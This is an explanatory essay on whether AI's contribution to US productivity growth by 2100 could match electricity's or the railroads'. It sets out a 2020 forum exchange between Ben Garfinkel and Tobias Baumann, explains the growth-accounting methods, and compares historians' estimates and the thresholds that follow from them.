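# Will AI matter as much as electricity or railroads this century? Definitions and probability estimates

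## The question and the terms it uses

Economists class artificial intelligence with a small group of technologies, among them the steam engine, electricity and the computer, that spread through most of an economy and change how the rest of it works. Electricity and the railroads have long histories, and economic historians have estimated how much each added to output. AI's history is short, so any claim that it will matter as much by 2100 is a prediction. That prediction has a clear meaning only once "as much" is defined in terms of total output, the pace of growth, the share of people in work, or prominence in history books.

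Two researchers discussed the question in this form in July 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had invited questions after a podcast interview about risks from AI. Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, asked him how likely it was that AI progress this century would be at least as transformative as the industrial revolution. He also asked for the probability of "the more modest claim" that it would be comparable to electricity or railroads. Garfinkel gave no number for the industrial revolution comparison in his reply.

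Part of the difficulty is that writers use the word "transformative" differently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out that some used "transformative AI" to mean a change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others meant something more drastic. Garfinkel also noted that AI runs on electricity, so part of whatever AI achieves could be credited to electricity, which complicates comparing the two.

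Garfinkel therefore replaced Baumann's question with one that an economist living in 2100 might answer. Compared with a world that never had the technology, did AI add at least as much to American productivity growth from 2010 to 2100 as electricity did from 1900 to 1940? He put the probability that the economist would say yes between 50% and 75%. He said he had no very principled reason for that range and might change his mind if he thought about it more.

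An operationalisation is a rule that turns a vague claim into one people can later judge true or false, and its threshold is the size of effect the rule requires. This operationalisation leaves out railroads, covers only the United States and relies on a future expert to judge the outcome. It is still much more definite than "transformative", but it uses several terms from economics, and the answer can change depending on how a reader interprets them.

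### What the economist in 2100 would measure

"Productivity" has two common meanings. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery goes from making 20 loaves per hour of work to 22, its labour productivity has risen by 10%. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that remains after economists subtract the contribution of more or better labour and capital (machines, buildings, software). They calculate that contribution by weighting each input's growth by its share of national income. Suppose output grows by 2.9% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, with 30% of income going to the owners of capital and 70% to workers. The inputs then account for 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 percentage points of output growth, and TFP growth is the remaining 1 point.

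Labour productivity in the same economy grew by 2.9 − 1 = 1.9%, nearly twice as fast as TFP. The extra 0.9 percentage points came from capital deepening, the growth in the amount of capital per worker. When a factory installs electric motors, or a company fills a hall with AI chips, the equipment counts as capital, and its ordinary return shows up in labour productivity but not in TFP. Garfinkel wrote only "productivity growth", which could mean either measure. Either works if the economist uses the same one for both technologies. Comparing AI's effect on TFP with electricity's effect on labour productivity would understate AI's effect relative to electricity's.

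Estimates for a single technology usually come in percentage points a year, which are easy to confuse with per cent. If growth goes from 1.5% a year to 1.7%, it has risen by 0.2 percentage points, or about 13%. Small yearly additions build up. An economy that starts at 100 and grows by 1.5% a year reaches 181 after 40 years. At 1.7% it reaches 196, about 8% more. Adding up the 40 yearly contributions of 0.2 percentage points gives the same 8%, and economists call that sum the cumulative contribution.

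The period chosen for electricity is 40 years and the period for AI is 90, but Garfinkel did not say whether the economist should compare totals or yearly averages. If electricity added 0.2 percentage points a year, a round figure (historians' estimates vary widely), its total over 40 years would be 8%. AI would need to add only about 0.09 points a year through 2100 to match that total, but the full 0.2 points a year to match the yearly average.

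It also matters whether the gains continue. A level effect raises output once, leaving the economy 8% richer than it would have been, and growth then returns to its old rate. With a growth effect, the extra 0.2 percentage points of annual growth continue, so after 90 years output is just under 20% higher than it would have been and the gap is still widening.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), economists at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve Board, see encouraging signs that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code, will raise the level of productivity. How much this adds to annual growth depends on how fast the economy reaches the new level. An 8% gain adds about 0.2 percentage points a year if it takes 40 years, or about 0.8 points a year if it takes 10 years, and nothing after that. They also classify generative AI as an invention that improves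 the method of inventing. If they are right, a lasting effect on growth is more plausible, because better research would keep producing new gains after the first ones ended.

The phrase "compared with a world that never had the technology" refers to what economists call a counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If output per hour rises from 100 to 150, but would have reached 140 without an invention, the invention's counterfactual contribution is 10, not 50. A technology with good substitutes will therefore have a small counterfactual contribution however widely people use it. Without electricity, the twentieth century would presumably have had better steam engines and gas lamps, and without AI, the twenty-first would have better conventional software. Nobody can observe either world, so the economist in 2100 will have to estimate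 both technologies' contributions.

### Why Garfinkel leaned towards yes

Baumann was a little surprised by the answer. As he understood it, AI in 2020 was adding very little to productivity growth, less than electricity, so a probability above 50% implied that something would speed up. He suggested that AI might be at an early stage, as electricity was in 1900, that progress in AI might accelerate, or that steady progress in something like general intelligence might raise productivity more than proportionally.

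Garfinkel mostly had the first of these in mind, and he argues for it using the idea of a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the three features that economists usually require of one: it applies across many industries, it keeps improving, and it works together with other innovations and encourages more of them. Breadth is a large part of why such technologies matter. A machine that doubles productivity in an industry making up 1% of the economy raises total output by about 1%, while a technology that adds only 5% to productivity in industries making up 80% of the economy raises it by 4%. *AI and the Economy* finds that AI has all three features, and argues that its indirect effects, through the inventions it makes possible, may be larger than the immediate gains.

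General-purpose technologies also tend to take a long time to affect the economy, and Garfinkel gave three examples. Inventors built the first serious electric motors in the mid-nineteenth century, but electricity had no big effect on productivity until the early twentieth. Computing advanced rapidly from the mid-twentieth century but had no noticeable effect on productivity growth until the 1990s. The first steam engines were built long before steam power began to matter much for the economy in the mid-nineteenth century. On this view, a small contribution from AI in 2020 is about what one would expect, and the 80 years then remaining until 2100 leave plenty of time for it to grow.

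Technologies like electricity take a long time to raise productivity because engineers have to learn them, other people have to build the infrastructure and invent complementary technologies, and organisations have to restructure. In the standard example, recounted in *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), factory owners in the late nineteenth century at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same floor plan, and they gained little. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that electrification needed decades of complementary investment before its potential showed up in productivity. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), which summarises David's work, also cites a 2000 finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt that firms that combined computers with decentralised decision-making had productivity gains three to five times as large as firms that only bought the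 technology.

Garfinkel added that the time to impact seems to be shrinking from one general-purpose technology to the next. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) later measured part of that time, the years until the first usable product. For electricity it counts 14 years, from Thomas Edison's first New York power station in 1882 to the Niagara transmission line in 1896. For computing it counts six, from the microprocessor in 1971 to the first popular home computers in 1977. For AI it also counts six, from the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. The next step, from first product to mass standard, has stayed at about four years.

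This is fairly weak support for the claim, because there are only three cases and the lag depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from the motors of the mid-nineteenth century would have made the lag for electricity several decades. More important, the count stops at a product that people can buy or use, while the wager is about productivity, which comes later. Firms adopt AI more slowly than individual workers do, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, and the same was true of electricity and the personal computer.

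The argument from delay shows that AI's small effect so far does not rule out a large one later, but it gives no reason to expect one. The historical cases are also a biased sample, because steam, electricity and computing are included for having eventually had large effects, while technologies that looked equally general and then disappointed are left out. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, treats the size of AI's effect and its timing as separate questions. The article says that AI may be as transformative as steam or electricity, and that if it is, history suggests the full impact will take time.

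The other consideration behind the 50% to 75% was the chance of an unusually dramatic acceleration, which would set AI apart from most earlier general-purpose technologies. The forum reply does not elaborate, but Garfinkel (2023) describes what may lie behind it in *The impact of artificial intelligence*. He argues that if AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, the closest parallels in world history are the industrial revolution and the Neolithic revolution, when people took up farming. Such a future would far exceed an electricity-sized threshold, so even a modest probability of it adds directly to the probability of a yes. He did not say how much of his range came from this possibility.

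### A lower number for a different question

Baumann found the argument from delay plausible and connected it with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's impact in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Even so, his own estimate for AI was much lower, at 25% to 30%. He would not go much above 50% even for the chance that productivity growth would rise significantly for any reason, to levels at least comparable with electricity's, because some evidence pointed to stagnation. And if growth did rise, the cause might be synthetic biology, genetic engineering or some social change instead of AI.

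The estimates of 50–75% and 25–30% are mostly answers to different questions, so the roughly twofold gap between them is not mainly a disagreement. Baumann's number is the probability that growth rises and that AI is the reason. The other estimate requires only that the economist in 2100 find that AI contributed a certain amount, whatever happened to growth as a whole.

Suppose American productivity was growing by 1.5% a year before AI and would have slowed to 1% without it, but AI keeps growth at 1.5% for the rest of the century. The economist credits AI with 0.5 percentage points a year, well above the illustrative 0.2 for electricity, and answers yes. By Baumann's test the answer is no, because growth never rose.

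Stagnation therefore lowers Baumann's number but not the other one. Elsewhere in the same session, Garfinkel said he was probably more concerned about stagnation than was typical in the effective altruism community. Rival technologies also matter less under his rule. A boom in biotechnology reduces AI's contribution only if biotechnology would have made up for the absence of AI.

Nearly every future that passes Baumann's test also passes the economist's, so one person could hold both views. Someone who saw a 28% chance that AI will lift growth well above its present rate, and a further 30% chance that it will only keep growth from falling, would answer 28% to Baumann's question and 58% to the economist's. It is hard to tell how far the two men disagreed, because neither gave a probability for the other's question.

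Both made considered guesses more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and neither derived his number from a model or data. Several kinds of evidence can now partly replace guesswork. Historical studies of electricity and the railroads supply the thresholds. Economic models predict how much AI could add, and figures on adoption and productivity show what it has added so far. Some surveys ask economists and forecasters for future growth rates. Others ask people to rank AI against earlier inventions, which is closer to an alternative Baumann suggested in the same exchange, asking whether people who could see the whole century would call AI the most important thing in it. A few forecasts extend to 2100, and bond and share prices indirectly indicate what investors expect.

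## How much electricity and railroads added to productivity

Economic historians have estimated electricity's contribution to American growth from industrial censuses, price records and counts of factory motors. Their estimates for the 1920s, when electricity changed factories most, range from 0.23 percentage points a year to almost 1 point. Estimates of what the United States would have lost without railroads in 1890 vary more widely, from 2.7% to 27%. Some of this variation comes from the data, but much of it comes from what each author chose to count.

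### Isolating one technology's share of growth

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into parts. If the owners of capital receive a share *a* of national income and workers receive the rest, then

output growth = *a* × capital growth + (1 − *a*) × labour growth + TFP growth.

Subtracting labour growth from both sides gives the version for labour productivity:

growth of output per hour = *a* × growth of capital per hour + TFP growth.

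Using income shares as weights assumes that markets are competitive, so each input earns what it adds to output. Under that assumption, an extra machine that costs $100 a year adds $100 a year of output.

To isolate a single technology, Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, divided both capital and TFP into a part that belongs to the technology and a part that does not. For electricity this gives

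electricity's contribution = (income share of electrical capital × growth of that capital) + (output share of the electrical industries × their TFP growth) + spillovers.

Electrical capital means power stations, transmission lines and motors. In the 1920s the capital of the electric utilities earned about 2.4% of national income and grew by 7.4% a year, so it added 0.18 percentage points to annual growth. The utilities' efficiency (TFP) grew by 2.4% a year, but this added only 0.02 points because they produced just 0.9% of output.

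Spillovers are much harder to measure. If a furniture maker rearranges the workshop around electric motors and produces more with the same inputs, the gain shows up as TFP growth in the furniture industry, where it looks like any other improvement. Historians have to infer the size of the spillover by checking whether the industries that electrified fastest also had the most TFP growth. Crediting the gain to electricity moves it from one industry to another and leaves the national total unchanged.

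### Two estimates for the 1920s

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) estimates total factor productivity (TFP) growth between 1899 and 1941 for 38 American industries, which together produced about 78% of the private economy's output. It puts TFP growth in the private economy at 1.3% a year, below the 1.7% that John Kendrick calculated in 1961 and that most later work relied on. Schooling explains much of the difference. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 who were in high school rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938. Kendrick's method didn't account for the gain in skills within each occupation, so his TFP estimate included that gain as if it were technical progress.

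An industry's contribution here is its TFP growth multiplied by its share of the economy's value added (sales minus the materials and services an industry buys). In the 1920s, electric utilities contributed 0.042 percentage points a year and makers of electrical machinery contributed 0.029, for a total of about 0.07.

Bakker and colleagues then looked for spillovers, using a method close to Paul David's. David had argued that electric motors raised TFP in the factories that installed them, beyond the return on the motors themselves. For 19 manufacturing industries, Bakker and colleagues compared the growth of electric motor power per hour worked with the change in TFP growth between 1899–1919 and 1919–29. Each extra percentage point of annual growth in motor power was associated with a 0.19-point larger increase in TFP growth.

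Across manufacturing, the spillovers added 0.60 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Manufacturing made up about a quarter of the economy, so they added 0.16 points a year to growth in the economy as a whole. Adding the direct contribution of 0.07 points gives 0.23 points a year, or 14% of the decade's annual TFP growth of 1.63%.

The spillover estimate is uncertain. With only 19 industries, its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate, and the study advises caution. It also found no link between motors and TFP growth in the 1930s. But the direct contribution more than doubled from its 1920s level, to 0.16 points a year in 1929–41. It averaged 0.09 points a year from 1899 to 1941. Spreading the 1920s spillovers over those 42 years raises the average to about 0.13, the closest figure available from this study for the period in Garfinkel's question, 1900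 to 1940.

Crafts, an author of both studies, had made much larger estimates in 2001, of 0.98 points a year for 1919–29 and 0.56 for 1899–1929. The two estimates for the 1920s break down as follows.

| Part of electricity's contribution, 1919–29 | Crafts (2001) | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth in the electrical industries | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Spillovers in manufacturing | 0.70 | 0.16 |
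| Growth of electrical capital | 0.23 | not counted |
| Total, percentage points a year | 0.98 | 0.23 |

Most of the gap comes from spillovers. Crafts took his figure from a 1999 study by David and Gavin Wright, whose results implied that electric motors added 2.4 points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. He multiplied this by manufacturing's share of output, about 30%, and assumed no spillovers outside manufacturing. The later study found 0.60 points in manufacturing, a quarter as much. It adjusts for workers' schooling and covers more industries than David's original test, so its figure is probably better, though its margin of error is wide.

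The rest of the gap arises because Bakker and colleagues counted only TFP, while Crafts also included the ordinary return on electrical capital. Adding his 0.23 points for capital to their 0.23 for TFP gives 0.46 points a year, a reasonable middle estimate for electricity's effect on labour productivity in the 1920s. His capital figures are rough. He had no data on the income that electrical capital earned, so he assumed it was proportional to that capital's share of the total capital stock in 1925. This overstates the contribution for the 30 years from 1899, because electrical capital was a much smaller part of the total at the start. He also measured the growth of capital, not of capital per hour, but this makes little difference. Electrical capital earned about 3% of income, so correcting for a workforce growing by even 2% a year would lower the result by only 0.06 points.

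Whether to count capital depends on what is being measured. Crafts (2004) explained in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that the economic historian Robert Fogel argued for leaving it out, because without the technology investors would have earned a normal return on something else. That is the right approach for estimating how much the technology added compared with a world without it. Crafts's larger totals measure how much of the actual growth came through electrical equipment, which is why he described them as gross figures.

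### Gordon's great inventions

The economist Robert Gordon claimed a much larger effect for this generation of technologies. He estimated in 2016, according to Bakker and colleagues, that American TFP grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970, compared with 0.46% from 1890 to 1920 and 0.64% from 1970 to 2014. He attributed the faster growth between 1920 and 1970 to four clusters of inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and entertainment and communications. He did not calculate how much each contributed.

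Bakker and colleagues calculated that, excluding spillovers, the four clusters added an average of 0.49 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1899 and 1941, or 38% of the total. Their contribution rose from 0.27 points in the first decade to 0.84 in 1929–41. Including spillovers, they accounted for about half of all TFP growth in the 1920s and 56% in the 1930s.

Nearly half of the 0.49 comes from wholesale and retail trade. Gordon had counted supermarkets among the products of the internal combustion engine, so the calculation includes the whole trade sector in that cluster. Shops and warehouses gained from trucks and cars, but also from becoming larger. Without the trade sector, the four clusters contribute about 0.27 points a year, or 21% of TFP growth. Much of the remaining TFP growth came from industries outside the clusters, such as farming, food processing and the railroads.

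Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer concluded that the great inventions mattered but did not dominate. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (2019), the journal version of their study, added that these inventions were less dominant than those of the British industrial revolution had been in their time. However, the evidence against Gordon stops in 1941. His wave continued for another 29 years, and TFP grew even faster between 1948 and 1973 than in the 1930s. These estimates would not include any large gains that electricity was still producing after the war.

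For comparison, Bakker and colleagues report that the industries that made computing and communications equipment added 0.43 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1974 and 2012. This is almost as much as all four of Gordon's clusters together. It was 54% of TFP growth in those years, a larger share than the clusters ever had before counting spillovers, because the rest of the economy was improving so slowly. A technology's share of growth can therefore be high because the technology raises productivity a lot or because the rest of the economy is improving slowly.

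### Steam and computing on the same scale

In 2001 Crafts examined whether computers had been a disappointment. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Using work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, Crafts calculated that computers, software and communications equipment had added 0.69 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, more than the 0.56 he credited to electricity in its first three decades of wide use. The contribution rose to 0.79 points in the early 1990s and 1.86 in the late 1990s. He concluded that economists had expected too much from computers too soon.

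Steam took longer to raise productivity than either electricity or railroads. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 British steam engines still supplied no more power than water wheels did. Watt's low-pressure engine used about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, the higher-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century used 5 pounds, and the best engines of the early twentieth century used 2. Water was cheaper for many mills until the price of steam power fell.

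Crafts (2004) estimated that stationary engines, railways and steamships together added 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth in 1800–30, 0.20 in 1830–50 and 0.41 in 1850–70, the highest figure for any period in his table. The 2001 paper's estimate for 1830–60, which excluded steamships, was 0.26.

| Technology and country | Period | Points a year | What the figure includes | Source |
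|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 | Capital and own TFP | Crafts (2004) |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.41 | Capital and own TFP | Crafts (2004) |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | Capital, own TFP, spillovers | Crafts (2001) |
| Electricity, US | 1919–29 | 0.98 | Capital, own TFP, spillovers | Crafts (2001) |
| Electricity, US | 1919–29 | 0.23 | Own TFP, spillovers | Bakker and colleagues |
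| Computing, US | 1974–90 | 0.69 | Capital and own TFP | Crafts (2001) |
| Computing, US | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | Capital and own TFP | Crafts (2001) |

Two differences in method affect the comparison with computing. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that costs the same but runs twice as fast counts as twice as much computer. Nobody has done this for electric motors or steam engines. Crafts compared American figures with British ones, which lacked the adjustment at the time, and estimated that it raised computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points a year. The computing figures also leave out spillovers, which nobody had managed to measure, and this makes computing's contribution look smaller. Without the quality adjustment, computing's contribution before 1995 looks about equal to electricity's in 1899–1929 and still far larger than steam's.

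### Why electrification took forty years

According to Crafts (2004), electricity gave its main boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. The lag for steam was about 80 years after Watt's engine. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, again found that both technologies had large effects after a substantial delay.

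David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe an abrupt rise in TFP growth in American manufacturing, from less than 1% a year over about three decades to more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Of 14 major industry groups, 13 improved faster than in the decade before. So many industries were unlikely to speed up at once if each depended on its own inventions, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected all of manufacturing.

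One cause was that electricity from the public supply became much cheaper after about 1914, as utilities built large central stations and joined them into regional networks. Utilities could do this only after political changes freed them from regulation by individual towns. Before these networks existed, many factories had generated their own electricity. Electric motors supplied just over half of the power used in manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

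Factory design caused a longer delay. In a steam-powered mill, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand within reach of the shaft, often on several floors, and the building had to be strong enough to support the shafts. Early adopters of electric power who kept their old floor plans typically used group drive, in which an electric motor turned a shorter shaft that ran a group of machines.

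The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts and belts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work required, so materials moved faster and workers carried them less. They could also stop one section for repairs or changes while the rest kept running. Much of the saving was in capital, since the same buildings and equipment now produced more. Capital per unit of output had been rising in most industries since 1899, but in the 1920s it fell in all but two of 17 major groups.

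Unit drive brought the largest gains in new buildings, and manufacturers whose old mills still worked had little reason to replace them. Many waited until the investment boom of the 1920s. The delay was therefore mostly a sensible response to the cost of scrapping usable factories, and better motors alone would not have prevented it.

David and Wright attribute only part of the productivity gain to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the restrictive laws of the early 1920s, and real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading at the same time. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced one another. For example, an electrified production line needed reliable workers because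 one careless person could disrupt the whole line. Because the changes happened together, a statistical comparison of industries cannot fully separate their effects, and some of the gain attributed to electric motors may have come from better management or a more stable workforce.

### What the electricity figures leave out

The standard estimates cover only electricity's effect on measured output, which misses some of its benefits, such as better lighting. Statisticians convert spending into quantities by dividing it by a price index. If the index follows the price of a lamp but not how much light it gives, a household that pays the same as before for brighter, cleaner light appears to have gained nothing.

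Household appliances raise a different problem, because national output excludes unpaid work at home. When a family bought a washing machine, its price entered the accounts once. If the machine then saved five hours of scrubbing a week, growth accounting counted those hours only if someone in the family used them for paid work, not if they went to rest, study or time with children.

Even within the paid economy, the coverage is incomplete. Crafts noted that historians had not seriously studied how electricity changed offices, although it may have reorganised them as it did factories. Gordon's scheme also puts telephones and cinemas, which run on electricity, under entertainment and communications. Counting them under electricity instead would add about 0.04 points a year to electricity's average for 1899–1941.

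These omissions all suggest that 0.23 points understates what electricity did for people in the 1920s. The main reason the figure might be too high is that electrification overlapped with other changes in factories. Nobody has reliably estimated the net effect of these errors, but the gains at home were probably large, and they would be the hardest to compare with those of any later technology.

### Railroads and the social saving

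In a 1964 book, Fogel asked how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods around the United States without railroads. The extra cost, as a share of national output, is called the social saving.

Crafts (2004) calculated that a horsepower of steam in Britain cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, at constant prices. British users had 9.659 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the £3.9 drop gave a social saving of about £37.7 million that year, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. A social saving is equivalent to the technology's own TFP contribution, so Fogel's work can be compared with growth accounting. Social savings leave out capital deepening and spillovers.

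Fogel's calculation covered only farm products. He separated long-distance trade from local transport from farm to market, as *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) explains. Rivers and canals were a fairly good substitute for railroads over long distances. Without railroads, the cost of shipping farm goods from the Midwest to the East and South would have nearly doubled, but that cost was small to begin with, so the increase would have been $73 million a year, or 0.6% of output.

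Railroads mattered more for local journeys, because the alternative was a horse and wagon. Fogel assumed that farmland more than 40 miles from a navigable waterway would have gone out of use, at a cost of $154 million a year in lost rent. Farmers nearer the water would have paid up to $94 million more for transport. These local losses came to 2.1% of output. Including long-distance transport, the total loss was $321 million, or 2.7%.

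Fogel regarded 2.7% as an upper limit because he had assumed that people would keep shipping the same quantities at the higher prices, when in practice they would have shipped less or moved. They could also have dug more canals, which he estimated would have removed 30% of the local losses. His conclusion that the economy could have managed fairly well without railroads overturned the common view among historians that they were indispensable. But it applies to farm freight and is only weak evidence about passengers or manufactured goods.

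### Measuring access to markets

Another method is to compare counties with and without a railroad, but a new line also affects places it does not reach. It may take trade away from a river port, or give a town already on the network new customers hundreds of miles away. A comparison between neighbouring counties would miss these effects or count them with the wrong sign.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with this by calculating each county's market access, which is roughly the sum of the populations of all other counties, with each counting for less the more it costs to send goods there. A new line anywhere in the country changes the cheapest routes and so changes market access in many counties at once. They built a digital map of railroads and waterways, found the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and compared changes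 in market access with changes in farmland values from 1870 to 1890. Land cannot move, so its price should reflect how cheaply farmers can get their crops to buyers.

Land values rose more in counties that gained more market access. Removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%. Farmland rent equaled 5.35% of national output, so the yearly loss would have been about 3.2% of output (0.60 × 5.35%). Canals and better roads would have made up for little of this loss.

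The result is close to Fogel's, although the method is quite different, and this makes both more credible as estimates for agriculture. The estimate changed considerably before publication, from 6.3% in a preliminary draft by Donaldson and Hornbeck (2012) to 3.40% in the 2013 version. More important, the method could not have produced a loss above 5.35% of output, even if every acre had become worthless. Donaldson and Hornbeck acknowledged that they had left out possible gains to consumers, other industries and invention.

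The growth-accounting figures for railways are of a similar size. In Britain, where railways competed with a well-developed canal system, Crafts (2004) found that they added 0.16 points a year to labour productivity growth in 1830–50, 0.26 in 1850–70 and 0.07 in 1870–1910. The TFP part, which is the part comparable with a social saving, adds up to about 5.6% over the 80 years and covers the whole railway industry. In the United States, railroads were still adding to productivity growth long after they had opened up the West. Bakker and colleagues found that the railroads' own TFP growth added 0.12 points a year between 1899 and 1941, more than the 0.09 from the electrical industries. Some of the railroads' contribution came from closing unprofitable track in the 1930s.

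### Why the newest railroad estimate is ten times larger

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been 27% lower without the railroads, ten times Fogel's figure. They used the same idea of market access as the earlier work and found a similar loss in land values, worth 3.5% of output. Their productivity estimate is larger because they dropped one of the earlier work's assumptions.

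Fogel's method, like standard growth accounting, assumes that an extra dollar spent on inputs produces an extra dollar's worth of goods. Under that assumption, if a mill closes for lack of railroads, the country loses the cloth but frees workers and materials that are worth just as much elsewhere. The only net loss is the extra cost of transport.

The census of manufactures suggests, however, that in county after county, nineteenth-century manufacturers sold goods for clearly more than the labour, materials and capital that went into them were worth. On average, making an extra dollar's worth of goods cost about 87 cents. Firms may have kept production low to hold prices up, or they may have been unable to borrow enough to expand. Economists call both input distortions. Where they exist, anything that leads firms to produce more creates a surplus, here about 13 cents for each extra dollar's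 worth of goods.

The railroads led firms to produce a great deal more. Between 1860 and 1880, counties with larger gains in market access used more materials, labour and capital, and their revenue rose by more than their costs. The railroads increased activity in places where there had been too little of it, but they did not reduce the distortions or make factories technically better.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg give an approximate calculation for the main part of the loss. In their model, removing the railroads reduces the use of inputs by about two-thirds, or 1.11 in logarithms. Total sales in the economy were 1.6 times value added, because many goods are sold more than once on their way to the consumer. Multiplying 0.132 (the average surplus per dollar of sales) by 1.11 and by 1.6 gives a fall of 0.234 in logarithms, or 21%. The other 6 percentage points come from differences between counties,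 since activity would have moved away from places where the surplus was largest.

The reasoning also reverses Fogel's argument that his figure was an upper limit because people would have adapted by shipping less. In an economy with distortions, shipping less means producing less, and some surplus is lost with each dollar of production. The loss therefore grows as people respond more to higher transport costs.

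The reliability of the 27% estimate depends mainly on whether the 13-cent gap between the value of goods and their cost is real. With no gap, the method would add no loss to the earlier estimates. Some of the gap could be costs that the census failed to record, or a reward for risk. In two of the paper's variations, the loss falls to 16.5% if distortions existed only in manufacturing and not in farming, and to 20.2% if the figures for capital, which are the least reliable, show no distortion. The effect remains large in these variations, but the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's statistical margin of about 25% to 27%, which covers only variation in the census data.

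The assumed size of the population matters even more. The 27% loss is based on assuming that workers would have come to the United States, or stayed there, only if their standard of living had been as high as it actually was. Without railroads, the country could have maintained that standard in 1890 only with 66% fewer people. Those missing people account for most of the fall in inputs, and therefore most of the lost surplus. The paper treats this as an extreme case. If the population had been 33% smaller, roughly the size of the drop without immigrants and their American-born children, the loss would have been 14%.

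With the population held at its actual size, the loss falls to 5.5%. This leaves out the direct saving on transport, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg add Fogel's 2.7% to get 8.2%, about three times his estimate. The 8.2% figure is the better one to compare with those for electricity, because growth accounting also takes the number of workers as given. However, it measures the surplus of output over the cost of inputs, not living standards. In the same scenario, workers would have been about a third worse off, because they would have had to crowd into the limited areas near navigable water and pay more for goods.

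## Ways to define an electricity-sized impact

A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will match electricity or the railroads has to pick one of the historians' estimates and then decide how to compare AI with it. Together these choices can move the threshold from 0.03 percentage points of growth a year to almost 1 point. Forecasters and economists have used or suggested six main definitions. Under them, AI counts as electricity-sized if:

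- its total contribution to productivity by 2100 is at least as large as the older technology's total;
- in its best years it adds at least as many percentage points a year to growth as the older technology did in its best years;
- it moves GDP per person onto a lastingly faster trend;
- it causes a large and lasting fall in the share of people who work;
- informed judges rank it level with electricity or higher;
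- people who have seen the whole century call it the most important thing that happened.

An ideal definition would rest on something measurable, make clear how much of the result to credit to AI, and give roughly the same answer regardless of the years compared, but none of the six definitions does all three.

### Adding up the contributions

Comparing totals gives AI a fairly low threshold. Bakker and colleagues estimated that electricity added 0.23 points a year to TFP growth in the 1920s, its best decade in their data. So on their estimates, electricity added at most 40 × 0.23 = 9.2% over the 40 years in Garfinkel's question. AI would reach the same total by adding 0.10 points a year over the 90 years from 2010 to 2100.

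That figure leaves out capital deepening. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, included it and estimated that electricity added 0.10 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1899–1919, 0.37 in 1919–29 and 0.20 in 1929–41. Multiplied by the number of years in each period, these rates add up to 8.1% (2.0 + 3.7 + 2.4). AI could match that with 0.09 points a year. Crafts's older estimate of 0.56 points a year for 1899–1929 gives a total of 16.8%, which AI could match with 0.19 points a year.

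The railroad estimates measure how much lower output or productivity would have been without railroads, so they have to be converted into gains. If productivity would have been 25% lower, railroads raised it from 75 to 100, a gain of one third, which is equivalent to 0.32% a year for 90 years. Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* gives Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimated loss as 25% for 1880 and 28% for 1890, close to the 27% they later published.

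The thresholds below come from simple arithmetic on the historians' figures. The historians themselves proposed no thresholds for AI.

| Estimate | Size of the effect | Points a year AI needs to match the total over 90 years | The older technology's own rate, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, TFP only, 1920s rate held for 40 years (Bakker and colleagues) | 9.2% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Electricity with capital deepening, 1899–1941 (Crafts and Woltjer) | 8.1% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
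| Electricity with capital deepening, 1899–1929 (Crafts) | 16.8% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Railroads, Fogel's estimate for 1890 | 2.7% lower without them | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Railroads, actual population (Hornbeck and Rotemberg) | 8.2% lower | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Railroads, smaller population (Hornbeck and Rotemberg) | 25–28% lower | 0.32–0.37 | 0.48–0.55 |

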